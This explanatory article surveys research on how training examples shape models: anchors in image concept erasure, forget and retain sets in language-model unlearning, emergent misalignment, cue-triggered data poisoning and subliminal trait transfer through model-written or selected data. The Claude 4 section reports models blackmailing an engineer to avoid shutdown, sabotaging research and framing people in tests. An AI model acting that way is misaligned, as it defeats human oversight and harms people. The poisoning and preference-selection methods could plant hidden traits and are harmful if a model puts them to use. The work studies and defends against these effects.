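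The list of candidate anchors is also a set of examples that someone has to choose. In one comparison, using the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gave 93.5% erasure and 94.4% preservation. Using ChatGPT's lists of 100 objects resembling each target raised preservation to 96.5% but lowered erasure to 41.8%. For "church", the search picked anchors such as "chapel" and "shrine" from ChatGPT's list, and the edited model still drew churches.

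### Protecting the neighbors

Erasing a concept can damage similar ones, which seems to be a reason to include them in the retain set. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) first measured this damage under five erasure methods, using each method's default retain set and an empty prompt for any method that needed an anchor. Before erasure, CLIP, a model that matches images to text, recognized 85% of the model's images of concepts that look like the target, such as tigers when the target is "cat". After erasure, that rate fell to between 64% and 66% for four of the methods. It stayed at 83% for the fifth, UCE, but CLIP also still recognized the erased target in 42% of UCE's images, compared with 8% to 25% for the others. Erasing artists did more damage, reducing recognition of similar styles from 69% to between 23% and 61%.

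They then erased "cat" again and added similar animals, such as tigers and panthers, to the retain set one by one. Images of the similar animals improved, though not to their original quality. Protecting unrelated concepts such as "house" and "boat" did not prevent the distortions. But as they protected more of the similar animals, the model also regained more of its ability to draw cats. Cats and tigers share fur, whiskers and a body shape, so protecting those features in tigers likely leaves the model much of what it needs to draw a cat.

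Amara and colleagues show this effect in sample images and report no rates, so we can't tell how many protected neighbors are too many. They also tried two anchors, "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh and "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat, and found no consistent benefit. Both are broad categories, which also performed poorly for Bui and colleagues, so we can't conclude much about closer anchors from this test.

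Extending the list of things to erase had a clearer effect. Erasing a concept together with its paraphrases left similar concepts with a score of 78.3 for freedom from distortions, compared with 71.9 after erasing the concept alone. Adding unrelated targets gave 71.4.

### Do some concepts depend more on the anchor?

*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven types of anchor for erasing 100 objects, 100 celebrities and 101 artist styles. It used SPEED, a method that calculates the new weights directly. For artist styles, 35% of the anchors failed to weaken the target by a set amount, compared with 11% for objects and 3% for celebrities. On average, styles kept 86% of their original score after erasure, objects 81% and celebrities 7%.

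The gap is probably smaller than it looks from these numbers. Judging by the reported averages, the original model scored about 0.95 on celebrities but only about 0.3 on objects and styles, so the researchers seem to have used different measures. The first figure is close to a face detector's accuracy, and the second looks like CLIP's similarity score, which stays well above zero even when erasure succeeds. In another test in the same paper, CLIP stopped recognizing a cat in any image, yet the similarity score only fell from 27.7 to 21.0. The averages also measure how hard a concept is to erase, not how much the choice of anchor matters.

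Comparisons within a category avoid the problem of scale. Zhang and colleagues moved one layer at a time from the edited model into the original to see which layers produced the erasure. For celebrities, a single layer accounted for 72% of the effect on average. In all three categories, anchors failed more often for concepts whose erasure was spread over many layers. The correlations were moderate, between 0.32 and 0.42, but they support the idea that one fixed anchor won't suit every concept.

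They also compared five types of anchor on ten targets, with everything else fixed. The table shows how much the target's score fell and how much nearby concepts lost.

| Anchor | Example for "cat" | Target suppressed | Nearby concepts damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with the target | kitten | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Looks similar | tiger | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| Broad category or empty prompt | animal | 12.9% | 2.6% |
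| Sibling with different defining traits | wolf | 15.5% | 2.3% |
| Unrelated | airplane | 25.3% | 4.5% |

Zhang and colleagues found that sibling anchors suppressed the target more and did less damage than broad or empty anchors. Unrelated anchors suppressed the target most but did about twice as much damage as siblings, whereas Bui and colleagues had found that unrelated anchors performed similarly to an empty prompt. Both groups favor an anchor that is close to the target without being a synonym, but they differ on how close. Bui and colleagues recommend using one spaniel breed as the anchor for another, while Zhang and colleagues consider a tiger too similar to a cat to be a sibling.

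SELECT, their own method, uses a language model to propose siblings, makes one of them the anchor and adds others to the retain set. Across nine objects, CLIP still recognized the erased target in 46% of images with an empty anchor, 36% with "ground" and 0.5% with SELECT. Recognition of neighbors stayed between 91% and 93%. For "cat", the anchor was "dog" and the retain set included lions, tigers and wolves, yet CLIP recognized no cats. So the cat need not return as it did in Amara and colleagues' experiment, and a suitable anchor may make it safer to protect neighbors. But SELECT also used a different erasure method, and the runs with fixed anchors protected unrelated concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor or the retain set.

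The celebrity test is cleaner because all runs shared a retain set of 100 other celebrities. With SPEED, choosing an anchor for each person instead of always using "a person" reduced recognition of the erased celebrities from 24.2% to 12.7%, while recognition of the others fell only from 89.3% to 88.7%. The researchers left siblings out of this retain set because some of them were also on the list for erasure.

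### Unlearning facts in a language model

Developers use *unlearning* to remove knowledge, such as private details or instructions for making weapons, from a language model. Most methods use two collections of questions and answers, a forget set and a retain set. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes how training raises the loss on the forget set, which makes its answers less probable, and lowers the loss on the retain set. Some methods instead train the model to refuse, so the refusal becomes a kind of anchor.

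Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tested how much these collections matter. They tried to remove 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using two versions of the training data. The coarse version asked direct questions about the disaster and protected other topics at various distances from it. The finer one, called SUITE, made these additions:

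- The forget set included reversed questions, which give the fact and ask for the event.
- The retain set included facts about the shuttle Challenger unrelated to the disaster.
- It also included questions with the same form as the forget questions, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish a race.
- Other retain questions used the same words in another sense, such as one about the Challenger Deep, a place on the ocean floor.

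The table gives the results for the original model and six unlearning methods on the same test. A fact counts as revealed if the model gives it in answer to at least one of the test questions about it.

| Method | Facts revealed, coarse data | Facts revealed, finer data | Retain questions correct, coarse data | Retain questions correct, finer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
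| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

For most methods, better examples improved both forgetting and retention. NPO became much better at forgetting but no better at retaining, and RMU never passed the forgetting test. The forget set and the retain set changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The reversed questions probably explain most of the improvement in forgetting. When asked reversed questions, NPO revealed 92% of the facts after training on the coarse data and none after training on the finer data.

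The coarse data also contained a confound, because "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set. The models therefore unlearned the word along with the facts they were meant to forget. When asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in "Challenger", every model except the one trained with JensUn++ gave a wrong or garbled answer. Correct answers about the shuttle's other history fell from 44% to between 0% and 16%.

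RMU, which pushes activations for the forget set in a random direction, reacted to every capitalized "Challenger" but not to the lowercase word. *BLUR* (2025) reported a similar effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Replacing one wrong option with a term from the forget set lowered RMU's accuracy from 61% to 50%, while the accuracy of the other methods barely changed.

### Which retained examples help

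The local damage seen in images also occurs in language models. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) derives it for a simple linear model, in which the unnecessary loss on a retained example grows with the square of its overlap with the forgotten one, so half the overlap means about a quarter of the loss. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that language models also degrade more on retained examples whose activations are closer to those of the forget set. It proposes showing the model those nearby examples more often during unlearning.

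The evidence that neighbors make a better retain set shows a smaller effect. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced questions about related people and topics in the retain set with general Wikipedia text. Scores on related knowledge fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with one method and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another, while forgetting hardly changed.

"Near" can also mean similar in phrasing. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, conclude that similar syntax may matter more than a shared domain or a relationship between the people and things described. Peleg and colleagues' question about Usain Bolt protects against damage to similarly phrased text, but a retain set chosen only by topic would leave that question out.

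The number of examples can matter much less. *RA²* (2026) cut a retain set of 500 Wikipedia texts to 25 and repeated them to keep the total amount of training the same. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 56.6% with 500 texts and 56.0% with 25, with no clear trend in between. This test gives little information about knowledge close to the forget set, and other measures of that knowledge moved up and down.

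Language models can also show a trade-off between protecting abilities and forgetting. *CLUE* (2025) removed knowledge about cyberattacks while adding between one and ten tasks to the retain set. Adding more tasks preserved the model's abilities better but weakened the forgetting. This resembles the return of the erased cat, but *CLUE* varied how many tasks were retained, not how close they were to the forgotten material. In Peleg and colleagues' experiment, forgetting was better when the retain examples were close to what was being forgotten. This may be because a model can keep facts about a shuttle's earlier flights without keeping facts about its last one, while a tiger's appearance overlaps with a cat's.

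### What to put in the forget set

If every forget question has the same form, the model may learn to suppress that form. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearning suppressed the words that recur in many answers, such as "The full name of the author is", more than the names the model was supposed to forget. Later training on harmless text with similar phrasing restored the sentence pattern, and the names came back with it. The paper proposes using a language model to rewrite the forget questions in varied syntax.

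A forget set can also be too narrow. A model that has lost a fact may still be able to infer it from other facts it retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with two forget sets of 236 examples each, one of which included such supporting facts. With all five unlearning methods, that set improved the score for forgetting, by between 0.033 and 0.167, but lowered the score for nearby knowledge, in one case from 0.857 to 0.745. Supporting facts also help answer other questions, so developers have to decide how much of that knowledge they are willing to lose.

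According to *Confess What You Know* (2026), including facts that a model never knew in the forget set destabilizes unlearning and harms the model's general performance. Developers could therefore first check which of those facts the model can produce. *PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to predict, before any unlearning, which other knowledge a given forget set will damage.

### Anchors for text

None of these language-model studies repeats the comparison of seven anchors. RA² varies the number of anchors but not their meaning. Reducing them from 5,000 to 512 lowered a score for knowledge near the forget set from 41.8 to 37.0, while general knowledge stayed nearly the same. The studies also don't compare people, events and skills to see whether some are more sensitive to the choice of anchor, as Zhang and colleagues did for images.

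Having an anchor seems to help. Peleg and colleagues removed four topics from Llama in sequence and counted how often it answered questions about them with gibberish. GradDiff, NPO and PDU, which only suppress the original answers, produced gibberish in 25% to 84% of cases, and some answers contained damaging, made-up claims about a real person. JensUn++, which trains the model to give a fluent refusal, produced no gibberish. A refusal target alone isn't enough, because JensUn also trains toward one and produced gibberish in 77% of cases.

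The best anchor for images may be a poor choice for facts. When someone asks for an English springer, a picture of another spaniel does little harm. The closest equivalent for the Challenger disaster would be a plausible but false time or cause, so the model would give misinformation in place of the forgotten fact.

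## How far does a model generalize from a set of demonstrations?

Demonstrations can change a model's behavior in situations they don't cover, much as erasure can damage concepts that the developers never listed. This happens because many rules would produce the same examples. Suppose every demonstration shows a chatbot giving bad advice about cars. The model could learn to give bad advice about cars, to give bad advice about anything, or to act like someone who wishes people harm. All three rules fit the examples, which never vary the topic, so the rule the model learns depends on the training method and on what the model had learned before.

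### Narrow examples, broad misbehavior

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment* (recounted in Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Experts surveyed before publication had not expected it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, and also by training a single rank-1 adapter, a very small set of added weights.

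Training a model on bad advice can make it misaligned in other domains, as training it on bad code can. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, about everyday relationships, its view of the world, and safety. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 9, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. About 45% of the answers were misaligned, while the original model very rarely scored that low. For career advice, the rate was about 95%. Training on a random 5% of the examples, roughly 300, produced the full effect, but training on 1% did not.

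The 45% does not mean that the model became uniformly malicious. Misaligned answers were most common on the safety questions. Paulo and colleagues say these questions are more likely to ask for advice, so some of the misaligned answers may reflect a habit of giving bad advice rather than ill will. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The figure also depends on grading: according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), rates shift substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

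Harmless versions of the same datasets don't produce comparable misalignment, so further training alone doesn't explain the effect. The effect also depends on the request that accompanies an example. Betley and colleagues found that models did not become broadly misaligned if the training prompts said that the insecure code was for educational purposes. In that context, writing insecure code no longer implied bad intentions.

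### Why a general rule can be easier to learn

A leading explanation is that the model already represents various characters, or *personas*, because its pretraining text is full of them. Fine-tuning could then fit thousands of bad examples by strengthening one malicious persona. Paulo and colleagues mention a similar case without malice, in which models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century then reason as if they were living in it.

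Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found several features for misaligned personas. One of them, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misbehavior most strongly and could predict whether a model would show it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models, including features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination.

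The steering results show that such features are sufficient to change behavior, but not why training strengthens a general persona when a narrower change would also fit the data. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues find that a model can learn the narrow task, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient.

A reader's comment on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an online write-up of the research, suggests one reason a model trained on bad medical advice might give bad advice on other topics too. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to recognize medical questions, and its loss is high whenever it misses one. Suppose it normally gives the next demonstrated token a probability of 50%, which is a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it mistakes one medical question in a hundred for a non-medical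 one and gives the demonstrated token there a probability of 0.01%, the loss on that token is 9.2, and the average loss rises from 0.69 to 0.78. A model that gives bad advice about everything avoids this extra loss because it doesn't have to recognize medical questions.

Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. They varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fit the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned outside that data, and found no strong example.

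The persona account is still contested. Wang and colleagues report that a few hundred harmless examples realign a misaligned model, which would make sense if training only had to switch the persona back. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments was largely due to a confound in response length. After the researchers equalized the response lengths without changing the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also found only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of the effect.

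### Keeping the lesson narrow with a KL penalty

If the general rule wins because it is cheaper to learn, developers can try to make it more expensive. Soligo and Turner did this with a KL penalty. They trained models to imitate bad medical advice, and also penalized them for departing from the original model's behavior in other domains:

total loss = loss on the medical demonstrations + β × KL divergence from the original model in other domains

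*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models trained on bad medical advice with a penalty for changing their answers to non-medical questions. A general malicious persona would incur this penalty, but a rule limited to medicine would not. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but did not give misaligned answers to general questions on other subjects, so the medical examples don't force a model to become broadly misaligned. Much like a retain set, the penalty supplies information the examples leave out about how the model should behave on other subjects.

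*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports two weaknesses in this defense. A small amount of training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread, as one would expect if the general solution is the more stable one. The penalty also makes it considerably harder to learn harmless tasks that differ from what the model already does, because it measures only the size of a change and so penalizes wanted and unwanted changes equally.

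### Teaching Claude why

Developers trying to make models safe often find that good behavior doesn't generalize far enough. When Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, but in these tests they could act through software tools.

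*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mainly attributes the misbehavior to a gap in that training. The researchers think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the prompt called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name.

They then trained Sonnet 4 on several kinds of demonstrations. The table shows how often it misbehaved, on average, in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

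| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, ordinary good answers | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, answers that discuss ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

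In the training examples that resembled the tests, Claude had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and a filter removed every transcript in which it used the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of these examples had little effect. To get better answers, the researchers added instructions about ethics, honesty and deference to people while Claude was writing its answers, then removed the instructions before training. They used the same filter, but the new answers more often explained why the unethical option was wrong.

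In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only comments on it. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to agree with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on the first drafts gave a misbehavior rate of 19%, hardly better than no additional training. In both formats, carefully reasoned answers reduced misbehavior much more than ordinary answers, which had little effect. On these tests, the reasoning in the answers seems to have mattered more than whether the situations resembled the test.

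Training on cases like the tests nearly eliminated misbehavior on the tests themselves, but Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it did not reduce misalignment on a separate, held-out automated assessment that covers a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior. Training on test-like cases can therefore make a model look safer than it is, and the test can no longer measure how well the training generalizes.

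Only the advice answers had gone through the final rewrite, so some of their advantage on the audits may come from better answers rather than from the less familiar format. A comparison of released models is consistent with the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's training had other changes as well, which may explain some of the difference.

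Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution without demonstrations. They trained a base model on generated documents about Claude's values and on stories in which AIs behave well, then gave it a small amount of general chat training. With a large collection of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other tests. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These models started from a different point than those in the table, and the 19% covers only blackmail, so we can't use these figures to judge whether documents or advice work better.

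In a smaller model, training on the constitution documents and good chat examples improved every measure in a lighter version of the audit. The gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that stories help because a narrator can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions, but they don't know whether any story about a kind AI would be enough.

### Too wide in one setting, too narrow in another

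Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gives a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues found that even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so the new beliefs were partly tied to the name "Claude".

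A few hundred pieces of bad career advice can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, while 10,000 examples of good conduct barely change its conduct in almost identical situations. Part of the contrast comes from the standards we apply. We find it alarming when a fault shows up in 45% of answers to unrelated questions, but developers would say that the training had generalized poorly if good conduct carried over to 45% of new situations.

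How much a model has to change probably matters too. An ordinary chat model almost never gives the bad advice in the demonstrations, so each example produces a large loss, and adopting a malicious persona reduces the loss on all of them. The ordinary good answers in the Claude experiment came from Claude itself, which already behaved well in 78% of the test cases. Imitating answers a model is already likely to give requires little change, and a small adjustment for one type of scenario may be enough. The answers that discussed ethics differed more from Claude's usual ones and had a much larger effect.

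Generalization also depends on which situations the model already represents as similar. Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts the activations for training and test questions in overlapping directions. The activations for a test question before fine-tuning also partly predicted how well aligned the answer would be afterward. A model may represent a chat about careers much like a chat about marriage, but represent either chat very differently from a story about an AI with access to company email.

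If so, developers can make a lesson generalize more widely by varying the parts of the context that should not matter. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to chat-based safety exercises and made the system prompts (the model's standing instructions) more varied. The tools were useless for the tasks, but Claude's behavior in the three tests improved faster during training. No experiment has varied all these factors together for good and bad behavior, so their relative importance is unknown.

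### The same example in different company

What a model learns from an example also depends on the other examples in the set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied "poisoned" examples, which are associated with an unwanted trait and always contain a cue, such as a particular name in the prompt. They found that adding clean examples of the same task, with neither the cue nor the trait, can strengthen the effect of the poisoned ones.

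One harmless version of the experiment used bird names. In the poisoned examples, the user was called Michael and the answers were obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. In the clean examples, users had other names and the answers were names from the same book that are still in use. The researchers then asked the trained models general questions and had a language model judge whether the answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. After training on the poisoned examples alone, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave such answers to Michael 8.1% of the time. Adding the clean examples raised this to 71.9%, while the rate for users with other names stayed low. Clarke and colleagues note that their judge was lenient, but that would not explain the difference between the two figures.

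The effect was smaller for misalignment. In the poisoned examples, an instruction openly asked the model to game the criteria for a task, and it did. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 7% of the time when the instruction was present, compared with 4% before training. Replacing some of them with clean examples raised the rate to about 16%. Without the instruction, the model behaved much as it had before training.

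Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, in which a penalty on large weights stands for the tendency to stay close to the original model. A simplified version shows the idea. Let the bird task be a strong feature with value 10 and the name a weak one with value 1, and let the trait have a strength of 1 in every poisoned example. Training then needs

10 × task weight + 1 × name weight = 1

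The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights gives the task a weight of 10/101 and the name a weight of 1/101. With these weights, the task accounts for 99% of the trait and the name for 1%. A general question from Michael contains the name but not the task, so the trait hardly appears. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the trait, pushes the task weight toward zero. The name weight then has to rise to 1 to fit the poisoned examples, so the trait appears whenever the name does.

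This hypothesis is simplified, and it doesn't explain why a large enough number of poisoned examples sometimes works without any clean ones. The experiments also used small models and data constructed for the purpose. Clean data doesn't always strengthen the poison, and in some earlier studies it had little effect or weakened it. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, it became misaligned on every kind of prompt. When they added a cue and general instruction data, the model misbehaved only on prompts with the cue.

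The clean examples separate two features that used to occur together, as short polite answers do in a politeness dataset. Here, the separation ties an unwanted trait to a cue that the developers may not know about. Developers could therefore find almost nothing if they test a model trained only on the suspicious examples, or if they test the final model without the cue. Judging each example in isolation also makes it harder to remove harmful ones from a mixture, because an example's effect depends partly on the clean data around it.

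## How do quirks pass from one model to the next through model-written examples?

Model-written demonstrations and preference pairs carry the habits of the model that wrote them. Developers can search for visible habits, such as a favorite word, but readers can't see others in the text. For example, a model can pick up another model's preference for owls from examples that contain only numbers.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

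After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI examined the model's verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time. The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI connected it to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select, which came with instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic.

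The instructions alone don't explain why the habit grew from one model to the next. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When the company compared answers to the same task, this reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for those without either word in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The creature words were confounded with the playfulness the developers wanted.

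The developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if mentions doubled from 10 to 20 per thousand answers with the instructions, they would also roughly double without them, from 0.1 to 0.2 per thousand. This suggests that training made the words more likely by a similar factor with or without the instructions, and did not teach the model to use them only in the Nerdy personality.

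Some of the text that a model writes during reinforcement learning later serves as demonstrations for SFT. The next model then learns to imitate a rewarded tic, which makes the tic more common in the next batch of answers. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Further checks also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

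OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it still had the quirk. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. For its coding agent Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction not to mention goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction also forbids mentioning gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

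The evidence about the reward is good because the comparison held the task fixed. The evidence for the loop through SFT is weaker. OpenAI found the words in the data but does not report comparing models trained with and without those examples, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from imitation and how much from further rewards.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Developers can filter out goblins because the habit consists of a word. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case in which the examples contain no such word, and called it *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the design:

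1. Researchers give a model, the *teacher*, a system prompt such as "You love owls."
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a *student*, which starts from the same model as the teacher, on thousands of these lists. The student never sees the system prompt.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

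The student often names owls far more than it did before training. It may also mention them in short stories and answers to everyday questions.

The numbers can carry the preference because the system prompt slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of MIT lecture notes, measure the connection between an answer and a system prompt by

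score = log-probability of the answer with the system prompt − log-probability without it

If the teacher writes its answers with the system prompt in place, the average of this score is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is positive unless the prompt has no effect on them. Each list of numbers is therefore, on average, a little more typical of a model prompted with "You love owls." Training on thousands of these lists moves the student toward behaving as if it had been given the prompt too. Syla and Li point out that neither model encrypts or decrypts a message.

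The student normally has to start from the same model as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues illustrated why with a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, which Feng and colleagues rebuilt. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no purpose. The teacher learns to recognize digits through the ten outputs. A student with the same initial weights as the teacher then learns only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to classify digits without ever seeing one. Because both networks start with the same weights, changes that make the student match the teacher on the extra outputs also tend to reproduce what the teacher learned about digits.

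Quirks transfer weakly or not at all between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested Qwen students on numbers written by an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, dogs or tigers. For each animal, the student named it less often than before training. Feng and colleagues used much more data, a million lists from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. A Llama student went from naming cats in none of 1,000 answers to naming them in a few percent, while Qwen students reached 57% to 80%.

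Quirks pass between model families more easily through prose than through numbers, but prose can also contain hints of the quirk. In an experiment called *phantom transfer*, a teacher with a preference for Catholicism answered ordinary questions, and a filter removed every answer that referred to Catholicism. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the remaining answers still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they filtered the answers with a stronger model, students with the smallest adapters named Catholicism about half as often, so some of the seemingly invisible influence came from hints that the first filter had missed.

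### What exactly does the student pick up?

A student that names owls as its favorite animal may have picked up the teacher's preference for owls or only the topic. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* by prompting some teachers to love a thing and others to hate it. When asked which animal they loved, students of teachers prompted to hate cats said cats in 39% of answers, and students of those prompted to love them did so in 42%, compared with 8% for the original model. For cats, the topic seems to have passed without the attitude. But students of teachers prompted to love the color crimson named it as their favorite 65% of the time, compared with only 3% for students of teachers prompted to hate it.

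Training on a teacher's output can also transfer related traits. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how this training changed the probabilities of 30 related answers, such as 30 colors. Training on the output of a teacher prompted to prefer emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 tests, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's answer gained the most in about 25% of tests, compared with the 3% or so expected if all 30 answers had been equally likely to gain the most. The transfer is therefore fairly specific, but a test that measures only the teacher's exact trait can still miss much of it.

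### Choosing ordinary preference pairs

In subliminal learning, a model with a bias writes the examples. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that nobody has to write anything new. Their method, *logit-linear selection*, takes an existing preference dataset and keeps the pairs that a biased system prompt explains best. For each pair, the teacher computes

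score = (log-probability of chosen − log-probability of rejected, with the system prompt) − (the same difference without it)

Suppose a pair contains two answers about baking bread. Without a system prompt, the teacher's log-probabilities are −60 for the chosen answer and −62 for the rejected one, a difference of 2. With the system prompt "You really love owls," they are −61 and −63.3, a difference of 2.3. The score is the increase in the difference, 0.3. Neither answer mentions owls, and the prompt makes both less probable, but it lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer slightly less.

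A single pair like this has hardly any effect, so the method relies on adding up many. As a rough guide, suppose the scores in a dataset follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one unit. The top 5% then average about 2.1 units, so with 10,000 selected pairs, the pushes toward owls add up to about 21,000 units. In a direction unrelated to the selection, positive and negative pushes mostly cancel, typically leaving about 100 units.

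Aden-Ali and colleagues trained students on pairs selected in this way. The training produced a preference for an animal, a misaligned "evil ruler" persona, and answers in Spanish even though the dataset contained no Spanish. Syla and Li add that Aden-Ali's team removed examples directly related to the target behavior.

These effects crossed model families. The explanation is that a model's log-probabilities behave approximately like a product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the question and answer, and that different models have roughly the same question-and-answer vectors. The same reasoning applies to examples made of number sequences, but their effects hardly cross families at all. This is likely because models from different families have learned similar associations between pieces of ordinary text, but not between owls and particular three-digit numbers.

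Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) independently replicated the effect in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, using the Tulu 2.5 preference data, a collection that developers train on. They had a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model score 740,000 pairs and kept 25,000, once for a system prompt about flattering the user and once for a malicious one. They shortened every answer to its first 20 tokens. Five student models, four of them unrelated to the scoring model, became more sycophantic or more misaligned than they were before training, and more so than students trained on random pairs from the same collection.

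Some developers use reward scores to select preference data, which could unintentionally bias the selection in the same way as deliberately using an owl prompt to select pairs.

### When only the judge is biased

Developers also use models to label pairs. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a biased judge can pass on a trait when an unbiased model writes the answers. A student model with no animal preference wrote five number lists for each prompt. The judge, another copy of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, computed how much a system prompt about loving an animal raised the probability of each list. The highest-scoring list became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer.

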